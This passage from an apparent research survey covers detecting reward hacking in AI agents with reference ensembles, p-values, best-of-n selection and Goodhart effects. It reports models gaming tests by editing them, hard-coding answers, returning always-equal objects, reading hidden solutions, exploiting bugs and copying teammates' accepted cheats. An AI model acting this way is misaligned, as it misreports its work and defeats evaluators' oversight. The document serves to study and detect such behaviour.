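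Another mismatch is that every map in an ensemble is finished and legal, whereas many of a model's attempts at a hard task fail. Suppose a reference model solves a task honestly in only two of 1,000 attempts. If an agent also solves it honestly, the agent's p-value is 3/1,001, or about 0.003, and an exploit with the same score would get the same p-value.

Sampling is much easier for an agent than for maps, because a model's separate attempts are independent and there is no mixing time. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) uses the same p-value formula as the global test to find outliers in data such as card payments and images. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) paid about $2,500 for 2,225 attempts at tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, or about $1.12 each. At that rate, the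 999 attempts needed for a p-value of 0.001 would cost a manageable $1,100 or so per task.

Independent draws still favor the methods the model usually uses, much as recombination favors compact districts. If a model nearly always solves a problem with the same standard method, an honest solution by another method may never appear in 1,000 samples. Its absence does no harm if the label is the score, but if the label is based on how the program is written, the honest solution would be flagged.

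### Tasks with a known honest result

Before trusting a source of comparison outputs, an analyst would want to know how often its outputs use exploits. Researchers can measure this with tasks where exploits are easy to recognize.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. One task asks for a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by *k* and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 with *k* = 3, the correct answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3. A correct program fails this test, so a program that passes was almost certainly written to satisfy the test rather than the instructions.

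The benchmark has 103 programming problems and 349 repairs to real software, each in two versions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. A language model wrote the changes. For the software repairs, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered test that either the known correct repair or an empty one could pass. They couldn't do this check for the programming problems because they had no standard solutions. Agents could read and edit the tests, though they were instructed not to edit them, and could submit up to ten times.

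OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off software repairs, 54 percent of the conflicting ones and 2.9 percent of the one-off programming problems. Some agents edited the tests or hard-coded the expected answers. Others returned an object that compares as equal to anything, or counted how often a test had called the function and changed the answer on the second call.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under one prompt and 1 percent under another, which told it to stop and report flawed tests. For OpenAI's o3, the strictest prompt only reduced the rate from over 85 percent to 33 percent. Four newer models that Roth and colleagues ran on the benchmark cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks, but on at most 2 percent of the tasks in *EvilGenie*, most of which an honest program can pass.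 A rate from impossible tasks therefore measures how often a model cheats when honest work can't succeed, and is a poor guide to how often it cheats on ordinary tasks.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, took the opposite approach by keeping the tasks solvable, planting exploits in them, and having the software record every use. Their 21 text games include Wordle, in which players guess a five-letter word. The player can also use a simulated file system, where a file may contain the secret word. In some versions, the game's code has a bug that fills out a short guess with letters from the secret word, so a one-letter guess reveals the other four.

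They tested 12 models in sessions of three games. The table shows how many sessions included at least one use of each exploit.

| Planted exploit | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a hidden solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Using a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Reading the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Inserting text into the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

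The overall average was 17.2 percent. Explicitly forbidding exploits reduced their use in every model tested but didn't eliminate it. The software detects only planted exploits, and it can't distinguish cheating from being curious about a file or accidentally running into a bug.

Difficulty had opposite effects in the two benchmarks. Models used planted exploits more on harder games, but cheated more on impossible tasks whose original versions were easy. Both results are plausible. A planted exploit is more useful when it is hard to succeed honestly. An impossible task can only be passed by cheating, and an agent that has to spend its time understanding a large codebase has less left to find a way around the tests.

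### What each ensemble would test

No published work appears to compare the following ensembles directly, but the benchmarks provide evidence about each of them.

| Comparison outputs | Null hypothesis | Honest outputs it would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | The model would have produced this without that training | Work that uses newly learned skills |
| Earlier or weaker model | A model of that ability would have produced this | Almost any better solution |
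| Same model, evaluator hidden | The model would have produced this without seeing how it is scored | Solutions that use visible tests to clarify a vague task |
| Same model, told to be honest | The model would have produced this while trying to follow the task's intent | Permitted shortcuts that a warned model avoids |
| Human submissions | A person would have produced this | Good solutions that people rarely think of |

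In each case, the reference attempts need the same prompt, tools, time and number of attempts as the suspect output, except for the difference under test. If the suspect output is the best of ten, each reference output should also be the best of ten. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate on ordinary software repairs from 80 to 83 percent, and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33 to 38 percent. The amount of reasoning also matters. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that all six models tested exploited their tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them.

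Developers can draw the ensemble from **the model before reinforcement learning**, the stage at which the evaluator's scores shape it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models from before and after this training. Exploit rates were 32 to 170 percent higher afterward, with average increases of 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on others. Thaman found exploit rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 12 to 16 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model with much more reinforcement learning. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

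The drawback is that training also teaches legitimate skills. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* already treats outputs far from the earlier model's as a sign of reward hacking.

 

The method in that 2025 paper flags a response when its p-value against the earlier model's outputs falls below a threshold such as 0.01. But genuine improvement can also move a model away from its earlier version. In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a penalty kept a model close to its version from before reinforcement learning. A strong penalty suppressed reward hacking, but it also kept accuracy within 3 points of that earlier version, losing most of the real gain. The earlier model may also be too weak to get far enough in a complicated task to find an exploit. The developer can easily sample from it, but outsiders often have no access to it.

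Outsiders can easily get an earlier or weaker model, but comparing against one makes it more likely that skill will be mistaken for an exploit. Extra time or attempts would help the weaker model catch up, but then the two models would be working under different conditions. An older model also doesn't necessarily exploit less. In the text games, OpenAI's o3 used planted exploits in 16 percent of sessions, compared with 8.5 percent for the newer GPT-5.4.

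Comparison outputs can come from **the same model with the evaluator hidden**. This is the closest equivalent to Kagan's approach to maps, because it keeps the agent's skills and removes only the suspected influence. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero. It also reduced performance on the ordinary tasks, because agents use tests legitimately to find bugs and interpret vague instructions.

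Hiding the evaluator from a model doesn't guarantee that its outputs will be free of exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three models looked for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks without seeing the evaluator's code, and found working exploits in 22 percent of them. The models were explicitly told to cheat, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical rate. Some exploits also need no inside knowledge, since a model that has learned to flatter judge models can flatter one whose instructions it has never seen.

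Comparison outputs can come from the same model with one extra sentence in the prompt telling it to be honest, but the effect of this instruction varies between models. Roth and colleagues put a folder with the reference solution and the tests into each of 89 terminal tasks and recorded how often agents opened those files under different instructions.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
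|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 34.5% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 17.4% | 15.9% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 2.3% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't open solution or test files | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The specific instructions work best, but writing them requires knowing the exploit, and an analyst who knows it can search for it directly. The general warning in the second row is the realistic option. It leaves four models with rates of 12 to 25 percent and doesn't help with Gemini.

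The first row is harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as a sign that agents shouldn't explore it, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to solve the task again without them. It is unclear whether this was cheating, because nobody had written down a rule about reading the tests.

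**Human submissions.** METR paid people to get the best scores they could on its tasks and knew of only one case of the kind of reward hacking it saw in models. People occasionally cheated in other ways, such as starting the clock late. But human work is expensive, and samples are small. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. With two comparison outputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3.

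Human submissions may also reflect help from AI. The participants in *AppSci-Bench* could use Claude Code, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) warns that access to AI tools may have inflated the human scores on one of its task sets. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks evaluators to state how much time people had and used, what resources they could access and what motivated them. Anyone using human work as an ensemble would need the same information.

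The same model with the evaluator hidden is probably the best starting point, because it comes closest to holding skill constant. But it keeps any exploiting habits the agent learned in training, so the model from before reinforcement learning would be a useful second comparison. An output that stands out only in the second comparison may just be better work. As with the Utah maps, analysts should choose the ensembles before they see any p-values.

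### When the comparison outputs cheat too

Suppose 2 percent of the reference outputs contain the same exploit as the suspect output and get the same top score, which no output reaches without the exploit. With 1,000 reference outputs, the suspect output's p-value is 21/1,001, or about 0.021. A test with a threshold of 0.01 will miss the exploit, and drawing more samples from the same model won't help. If none of the reference outputs contained the exploit, the p-value would be about 0.001.

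Bashari and colleagues proved that contamination makes this kind of test too cautious, as long as the contaminating items tend to score higher than the rest. The test then misses more outliers rather than wrongly flagging more normal items. They measured this effect on six sets of images with a threshold of 0.01. When 5 percent of the reference images were outliers, the test caught about half as many outliers as it did with a clean reference set.

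Deleting the highest-scoring 5 percent of the reference set removes legitimate items along with the outliers. In the same experiments, it raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6 percent, when the target was 1 percent. Labeling the 50 highest scorers and removing only the confirmed outliers worked much better, recovering most of the lost power and keeping false alarms at 0.8 percent. For an AI ensemble, someone would have to read the 50 highest-scoring reference outputs and recognize the exploits among them, which METR found can take careful reading and familiarity with the task.

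A model can also learn exploits before its own reinforcement learning, by training on another model's outputs. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target but can also pass by changing the target or rewriting the test. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2 percent of these were exploits, which the filter couldn't remove because they passed too.

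Without these examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When trained on the examples first, most of the other six did too, and two of those eventually cheated more than 96 percent of the time. But after training on the examples and before reinforcement learning, their cheating rates were still close to zero. Such a model could therefore supply an ensemble with little cheating in it, even though the model was likely to learn the exploit later.

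That may not hold for every model. In the comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, OLMo had the smallest increase, 32 percent. Its earlier version had trained on the outputs of two models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) avoided the problem by using small models from late 2024, which it describes as the last generation before this kind of reinforcement learning became standard. Those models are now two years old, so comparing a current agent with them would mostly measure progress in skill.

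### Agents that copy each other

Many AI agents now work in groups and read each other's work. The outputs of a single group, even a large one, may not be a suitable ensemble because the agents may have influenced each other.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on *ImpossibleBench* problems with one faulty test. A rule forbade them to bypass tests or hard-code answers, but they could stop and report the problem. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could see in a shared file the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

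Those two figures may exaggerate the effect, because the agents that saw cheats may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid planted the records and varied only the number of accepted cheats. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. The 44 percent starting rate probably comes from telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that statement alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

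Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

The p-value formula assumes that one reference output tells us nothing about the next. In these teams, one agent's cheat makes the next agent's cheat much more likely, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A rough formula shows how much information this costs. If the outcomes of *n* teammates have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating how often agents cheat they are worth about

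n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, a team of 16 is worth fewer than two. An ensemble of 1,600 outputs from 100 such teams would contain only about 188 independent draws. Even that assumes the teams have no contact with each other. If all 1,600 agents share one record, the whole ensemble may depend on whether somebody happened to find the exploit early.

Cheats can also spread between agents when no one has planted one. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents whose shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, including fake ones that other agents then found. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that, in a different case, the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat when they found each other's messages. Even if they were, their outputs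 would not be independent.

An analyst can avoid most of this by giving each reference attempt a new conversation and a private copy of the task. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so notes are best left out too.

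The rule about matching conditions causes a problem if the suspect agent worked in a team. Giving the reference agents the same shared record would match the suspect's situation, but if the record contains an accepted cheat, most of them may copy it and the exploit will look normal. The record should therefore keep the task information and honest work that the suspect could see, but leave out the cheats. Someone has to identify the cheats first, and any they miss will end up in the baseline.

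## What an extreme score can and cannot show

Once an analyst has comparison outputs, the easiest test to run on an AI agent is the global test with the evaluator's own score as the label. A low p-value is good evidence that the output isn't an ordinary draw from the reference model. But most of the many ways to get a high score involve no exploit.

### Bits of selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring an optimizer by how small a target it hits. Rank all the possible outcomes by preference, find the share that are at least as good as the one the optimizer achieved, and convert that share to bits:

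bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

Half of all outcomes corresponds to 1 bit, one in 1,024 to 10 bits, and one in a million to 19.9 bits. If the outcomes come from the reference model and are ranked by the evaluator's score, the rank p-value estimates this share. Bits of selection are therefore the same p-value on a logarithmic scale, which is convenient for very small numbers but adds no information.

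*How to measure optimisation power*, a later post, objects that it is unclear what counts as a random try. If a try is a random string of letters, any working program is astronomically unlikely. Choosing a reference model solves this problem for AI agents, since a random try is then one attempt by that model at the same task. But the score depends on the model chosen, so the same program could have 15 bits relative to a weak model and 2 bits relative to a strong one.

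The size of the ensemble limits the bits an analyst can measure, just as it limits the p-value. Measuring 20 bits on one of Roth, Bercovich and Efroni's terminal tasks would take about a million attempts and cost over $1.1 million. A pass-or-fail evaluator lowers this limit. If half of the reference attempts pass, any output that passes has exactly 1 bit, including one that rewrote the tests.

Yudkowsky argued that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter replied that this seems to repeat the fallacy behind p-values, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the actual result is with and without an optimizer, not on the chance of a result at least as good. In the commenter's example, any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits of optimization, so a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though only one random outcome in 1,024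 is as good.

The same can happen with an exploit. Suppose the only known exploit for a task always produces a perfect score of 100, and an agent scores 97, which only one reference output in 1,000 reaches. The p-value is low, but the known exploit can't have produced this score.

### The best of a thousand tries

In best-of-*n* sampling, a developer draws *n* outputs from a model, scores them all with the evaluator, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the model is the reference model, every candidate is an ordinary reference output, so only the selection makes the winner unusual.

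The chance that a single draw misses the top share *a* of outputs is 1 − *a*. All *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*, so the best of them falls in the top share with probability

1 − (1 − a)^n

The chance that the best of a set of ordinary outputs lands in the top 0.1 percent of the reference distribution is 1 percent with 10 draws, 9.5 percent with 100, and 63 percent with 1,000. If the analyst knew that distribution exactly, a test with a threshold of 0.001 would therefore flag most developers who kept the best of 1,000 ordinary outputs. If the analyst instead has 999 reference outputs, the developer's best output has to beat all of them to get a p-value of 0.001. With no ties, the chance of that is 50 percent, because the highest of all 1,999 draws has to be one of the developer's 1,000.

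AI researchers more often measure selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. Each output has a probability under the new process and a probability under the reference model. The divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the new process's outputs. Its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

1. Let *u* be the share of reference outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
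2. The best of *n* draws is below *u* only if all *n* are, which has probability *u*^*n*. Differentiating gives *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1), which is how many times more likely best-of-*n* is than a single draw to produce an output of that rank.
3. The logarithm of this ratio is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*. For the best of *n* draws, *u*^*n* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so log *u* averages −1/*n*.

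The divergence is therefore

log n − (n − 1)/n

With 1,000 draws, this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats.

The derivation assumes that scores vary continuously, without ties. In general the formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers have used it as if it were always exact. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-*n* soon produces the better output almost every time, but that output is at most twice as likely as before, so the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws and keeps growing as *n* increases.

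The gap is small if no single output is likely. When every output scores differently and none has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, which is 0.002 nats for 1,000 draws and a δ of one in a billion. Long programs may well meet this condition. Short answers usually don't, and for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was clearly too high at about 20 draws. Ties in score also make the formula too high. If an evaluator only passes or fails programs and half of them pass, choosing a passing program at random can't produce more than 0.69 nats, however many different programs there are.

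A developer could also keep drawing outputs until one reaches a fixed score. If a share *a* of reference outputs reach that score, the divergence is exactly log(1/*a*) nats, which is the bits of selection converted to nats. Reaching the top 0.1 percent takes 1,000 draws on average and gives a divergence of about 6.9 nats, or 10 bits.

All of this selection may be harmless. If a developer has a model write 1,000 correct programs and keeps the fastest, that program is an extreme outlier because it is better. An analyst who knows the number of draws, *n*, can correct for selection by replacing the share *a* with 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. The best of 1,000 draws then needs to be in the top millionth, rather than the top thousandth, for a p-value of 0.001, and the analyst needs about a million reference outputs to recognize such a result.

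### Private tries on a public leaderboard

The correction doesn't work if developers hide how many tries they made. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the leaderboard let a small group of companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the paper covers.

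The leaderboard's statistical model assumes that the published results are an unbiased sample. Dropping the lower scores violates this assumption and inflates the rankings. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private variants on the real leaderboard and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the variants were identical or only slightly different.

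The result for identical models is the most informative because any difference between their scores is measurement error, so keeping the highest score selects only for error. When the variants differ in quality, the highest scorer is also likely to be a better model, so only part of the gain comes from error. A reader who sees one published score can't tell how large that part is.

### How much of a high score is quality

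Suppose an output's score is the sum of its quality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The top 0.1 percent of scores start 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, at 4.37. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this score on average, and the expected quality is 2.19. An output with this score has only about a one in 1,000 chance of having below-average quality.

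*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a general rule for normally distributed quality and error: the share of the score that comes from quality is, on average, the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the error has three times the variance of quality, an average of a quarter of a high score comes from quality. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that picking the top score is still the best strategy in such a case and will probably find something very good.

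This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. The table compares normal error with heavy-tailed error (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Quality is normal in both cases.

| Cutoff | Score, normal error | Expected quality | Score, heavy-tailed error | Expected quality |
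|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 3.29 | 1.64 | 3.36 | 1.50 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.37 | 2.19 | 6.25 | 0.73 |
| Top 0.01% | 5.26 | 2.63 | 13.0 | 0.32 |
| Top millionth | 6.72 | 3.36 | 59.7 | 0.07 |

At the top 1 percent, the two cases are hard to tell apart. At the top millionth, both outputs have 20 bits of selection, but one is excellent and the other is barely better than average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves, under four conditions, that when the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average quality of outputs above the cutoff eventually falls back to the average of unselected outputs as the cutoff rises.

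1. Quality and error are independent.
2. Average quality is finite.
3. The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger requirement than a heavy tail. If two such errors add up to something huge, one of them is nearly always responsible for almost all of it.
4. Extreme quality is much rarer than equally extreme error. Formally, for some power *p* greater than 1, *t*^*p* times the chance that quality exceeds *t*, divided by the chance that error does, goes to zero as *t* grows.

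Conversely, they prove that average quality grows without limit as the cutoff rises if the error is independent, its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit.

In the table, the heavy-tailed case would be recognizable from the raw scores, because 59.7 is extreme next to an ordinary spread of 1.4. But a huge score doesn't prove a huge error. The theorem also holds with quality and error swapped, so if quality has the heavy tail, an extreme score is nearly all quality. An analyst would need to know which tail is heavier, and can't learn that from the scores alone. Many evaluators also have a maximum score, which hides such outliers.

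Independence is a strong assumption. Arbital's page describes a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased and normally distributed, yet choosing the action with the highest estimate leads to a bad action about 90 percent of the time. An agent could have the same problem if its evaluator is least reliable on strange, low-quality outputs.

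Kwa and colleagues have a similar counterexample with light-tailed error. Quality is normal, and the evaluator makes errors (with a standard deviation of 2) only on outputs whose quality is between −1 and 1. As the cutoff rises, nearly all the top scores belong to these mediocre outputs, so their average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better outputs within this group still have an advantage.)

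Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model, used the larger reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and searched for sequences that would score unusually high. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed error, though one result on random sequences was ambiguous. The researchers also couldn't search every possible text, and they doubted that error and quality are independent in practice. A coding agent's test suite is probably a worse case than either reward model, because a program with hard-coded answers gets full marks with almost no quality, so the error is as large as the scoring allows.

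The same paper shows why a small divergence from the reference model is not reassuring. Developers often penalize divergence during training to keep the model close to its earlier behavior, but if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little divergence. Suppose the reference model uses an exploit once in a million attempts, and the exploit adds 10,000 points. An agent that uses it once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains an average of 10 points with a divergence of 0.006 nats. The harmless best-of-1,000 developer has a divergence of 5.9 nats, about a thousand times as much.

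### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labeled by the large model. They then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models, using best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold reward of the resulting answers.

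The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and the formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

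Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if quality peaked at the best of 19 draws, the gain would disappear by about 8,100 draws. An analyst looking at the smaller model's scores would find about nine more bits of selection there than at the peak.

Independent normal error can't explain the decline, because expected quality would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attributed the decline to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which selection favors outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better within the training data but not beyond a certain length. Kwa and colleagues also suspected that error and quality were dependent, though they noted that OpenAI's reward models might have had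 heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold reward, so Gao and colleagues advised against using divergence to compare optimization methods. Some changes to a model increase divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. The size of the language model that wrote the answers had little effect on the gap between the proxy and gold rewards.

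The pattern also appears in other setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained against evaluators that grade each step of their reasoning got near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated. Part of the gain in score came from changes in style.

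Stronger selection with a flawed evaluator doesn't always reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an evaluator that adds the same number of points to every output still ranks them perfectly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and others that describes four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: quality may keep improving, improve and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then improve. An analyst who knows only how much selection was applied therefore can't tell whether more of it helped.

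Better training data for the evaluator delays the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much improvement a reward model can support if it learned from *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. When quality is normal, they prove that the gain is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the divergence in nats, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* is larger than the second term, further selection can't raise this limit.

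In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced people. Smaller reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons and then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gain grew roughly with the square root of log *M*, as the theory predicts. For the smallest of these reward models, log *M* itself fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the gain clearly grew much more slowly than *M* or its square root.

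The limit also restricts how much real improvement a given amount of selection can produce. At 5.9 nats, the average gain in quality is at most 3.4 standard deviations, even with unlimited data. A perfect evaluator would come close to this, since the best of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The gain has no corresponding minimum, because the selection may have acted entirely on the evaluator's errors.

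The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that developers can also slow the decline by repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback, but that each round helps less than the one before.

### Averages as a warning sign

Developers who monitor training usually look at statistics for many outputs rather than the rank of one. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether three common statistics reveal reward hacking in an image generator: the average reward, its standard deviation, and the divergence from a reference distribution. It concludes that none is sufficient.

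Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, which makes images from written prompts, against four reward models. Two of these, CLIP and ICT, score how well an image matches its prompt, and the other two, HPS and HP, predict which images people prefer. Human experts judged that the generator began exploiting HPS at step 200 of training. The images became oversaturated and too sharp, with vertical stripes.

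Ba and colleagues first compared three prompts at step 300, when the hacking was already under way, using 50 images for each. The statistics differed greatly between prompts. The average CLIP reward, for example, was 0.22 for one, 0.14 for another and 0.30 for the third. Each training step uses different prompts, so the statistics would vary from step to step even if nothing were wrong, and no fixed threshold would work.

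They then followed a single prompt from step 100 to step 500, again with 50 images each time. The average and the standard deviation showed no clear break at step 200. The average HPS reward even fell slightly, from 0.2556 to 0.2528, although HPS was the reward model the experts blamed. The divergence did jump, but for all four reward models at once.

| Reward model | Divergence at step 100 | Divergence at step 200 |
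|---|---|---|
| ICT | 6.0 | 13.9 |
| CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 |
| HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 |
| HP | 4.8 | 14.2 |

A developer could therefore use the divergence to tell that something had gone wrong, but not which reward model was responsible. Even that warning may be unreliable, because at step 300 all four values were back near or below their step 100 levels, though the hacking had not stopped. The timing is uncertain, however, because the paper lists the same values under step 400 in one table and step 300 in another.

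The study is limited evidence against ensemble tests because it covers one image generator and a handful of prompts, and it examines averages over groups of images instead of ranking individual outputs. A separate ensemble for each task would also avoid the problem of differences between prompts, because it would compare an output only with other attempts at the same task. The second problem would remain, since finding an unusual output doesn't show whether a flaw in the evaluator produced it, or what that flaw was.

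Ba and colleagues instead had GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, look for signs of hacking. It relied on descriptions of the typical damage each reward model causes, which the researchers had compiled from earlier failures. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5 percent of 200 images.

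## Looking for outliers in representations and behavior

A hard-coded program can score as well as one that solves the task, so some researchers ignore the score and check whether an output is unusual. This requires measuring how much it differs from other outputs. They have tried comparing models' choices of action, a reward model's internal representation of each output, and summaries of what agents did.

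### Distance from a trusted policy

An early version comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents in simulations with slightly wrong evaluators. In one simulation, the agent controlled cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the evaluator rewarded high average speed. Small models merged normally, but larger ones stopped on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast and left their own passengers stuck. The change came suddenly at a certain model size, so extrapolating from smaller models would have given developers no warning.

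Pan and colleagues proposed to catch such cases by comparing an agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions, with a trusted policy. A trusted policy is one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily excellent.

1. Run the suspect policy in the simulation.
2. At regular intervals, take the situation it has reached and compute how likely each policy would be to choose each action there.
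3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The researchers used two standard measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. Both are zero if the policies would act identically.
4. Combine the distances from the whole run into one number, such as their mean or their range.

The researchers tested the detectors on 74 policies for five tasks. One of them had labeled 38 of these policies problematic and the rest acceptable, based on the true goal. The table shows how often a detector gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guessed would do this 50 percent of the time.

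| Task and flaw in the evaluator | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, only part of the road measured | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
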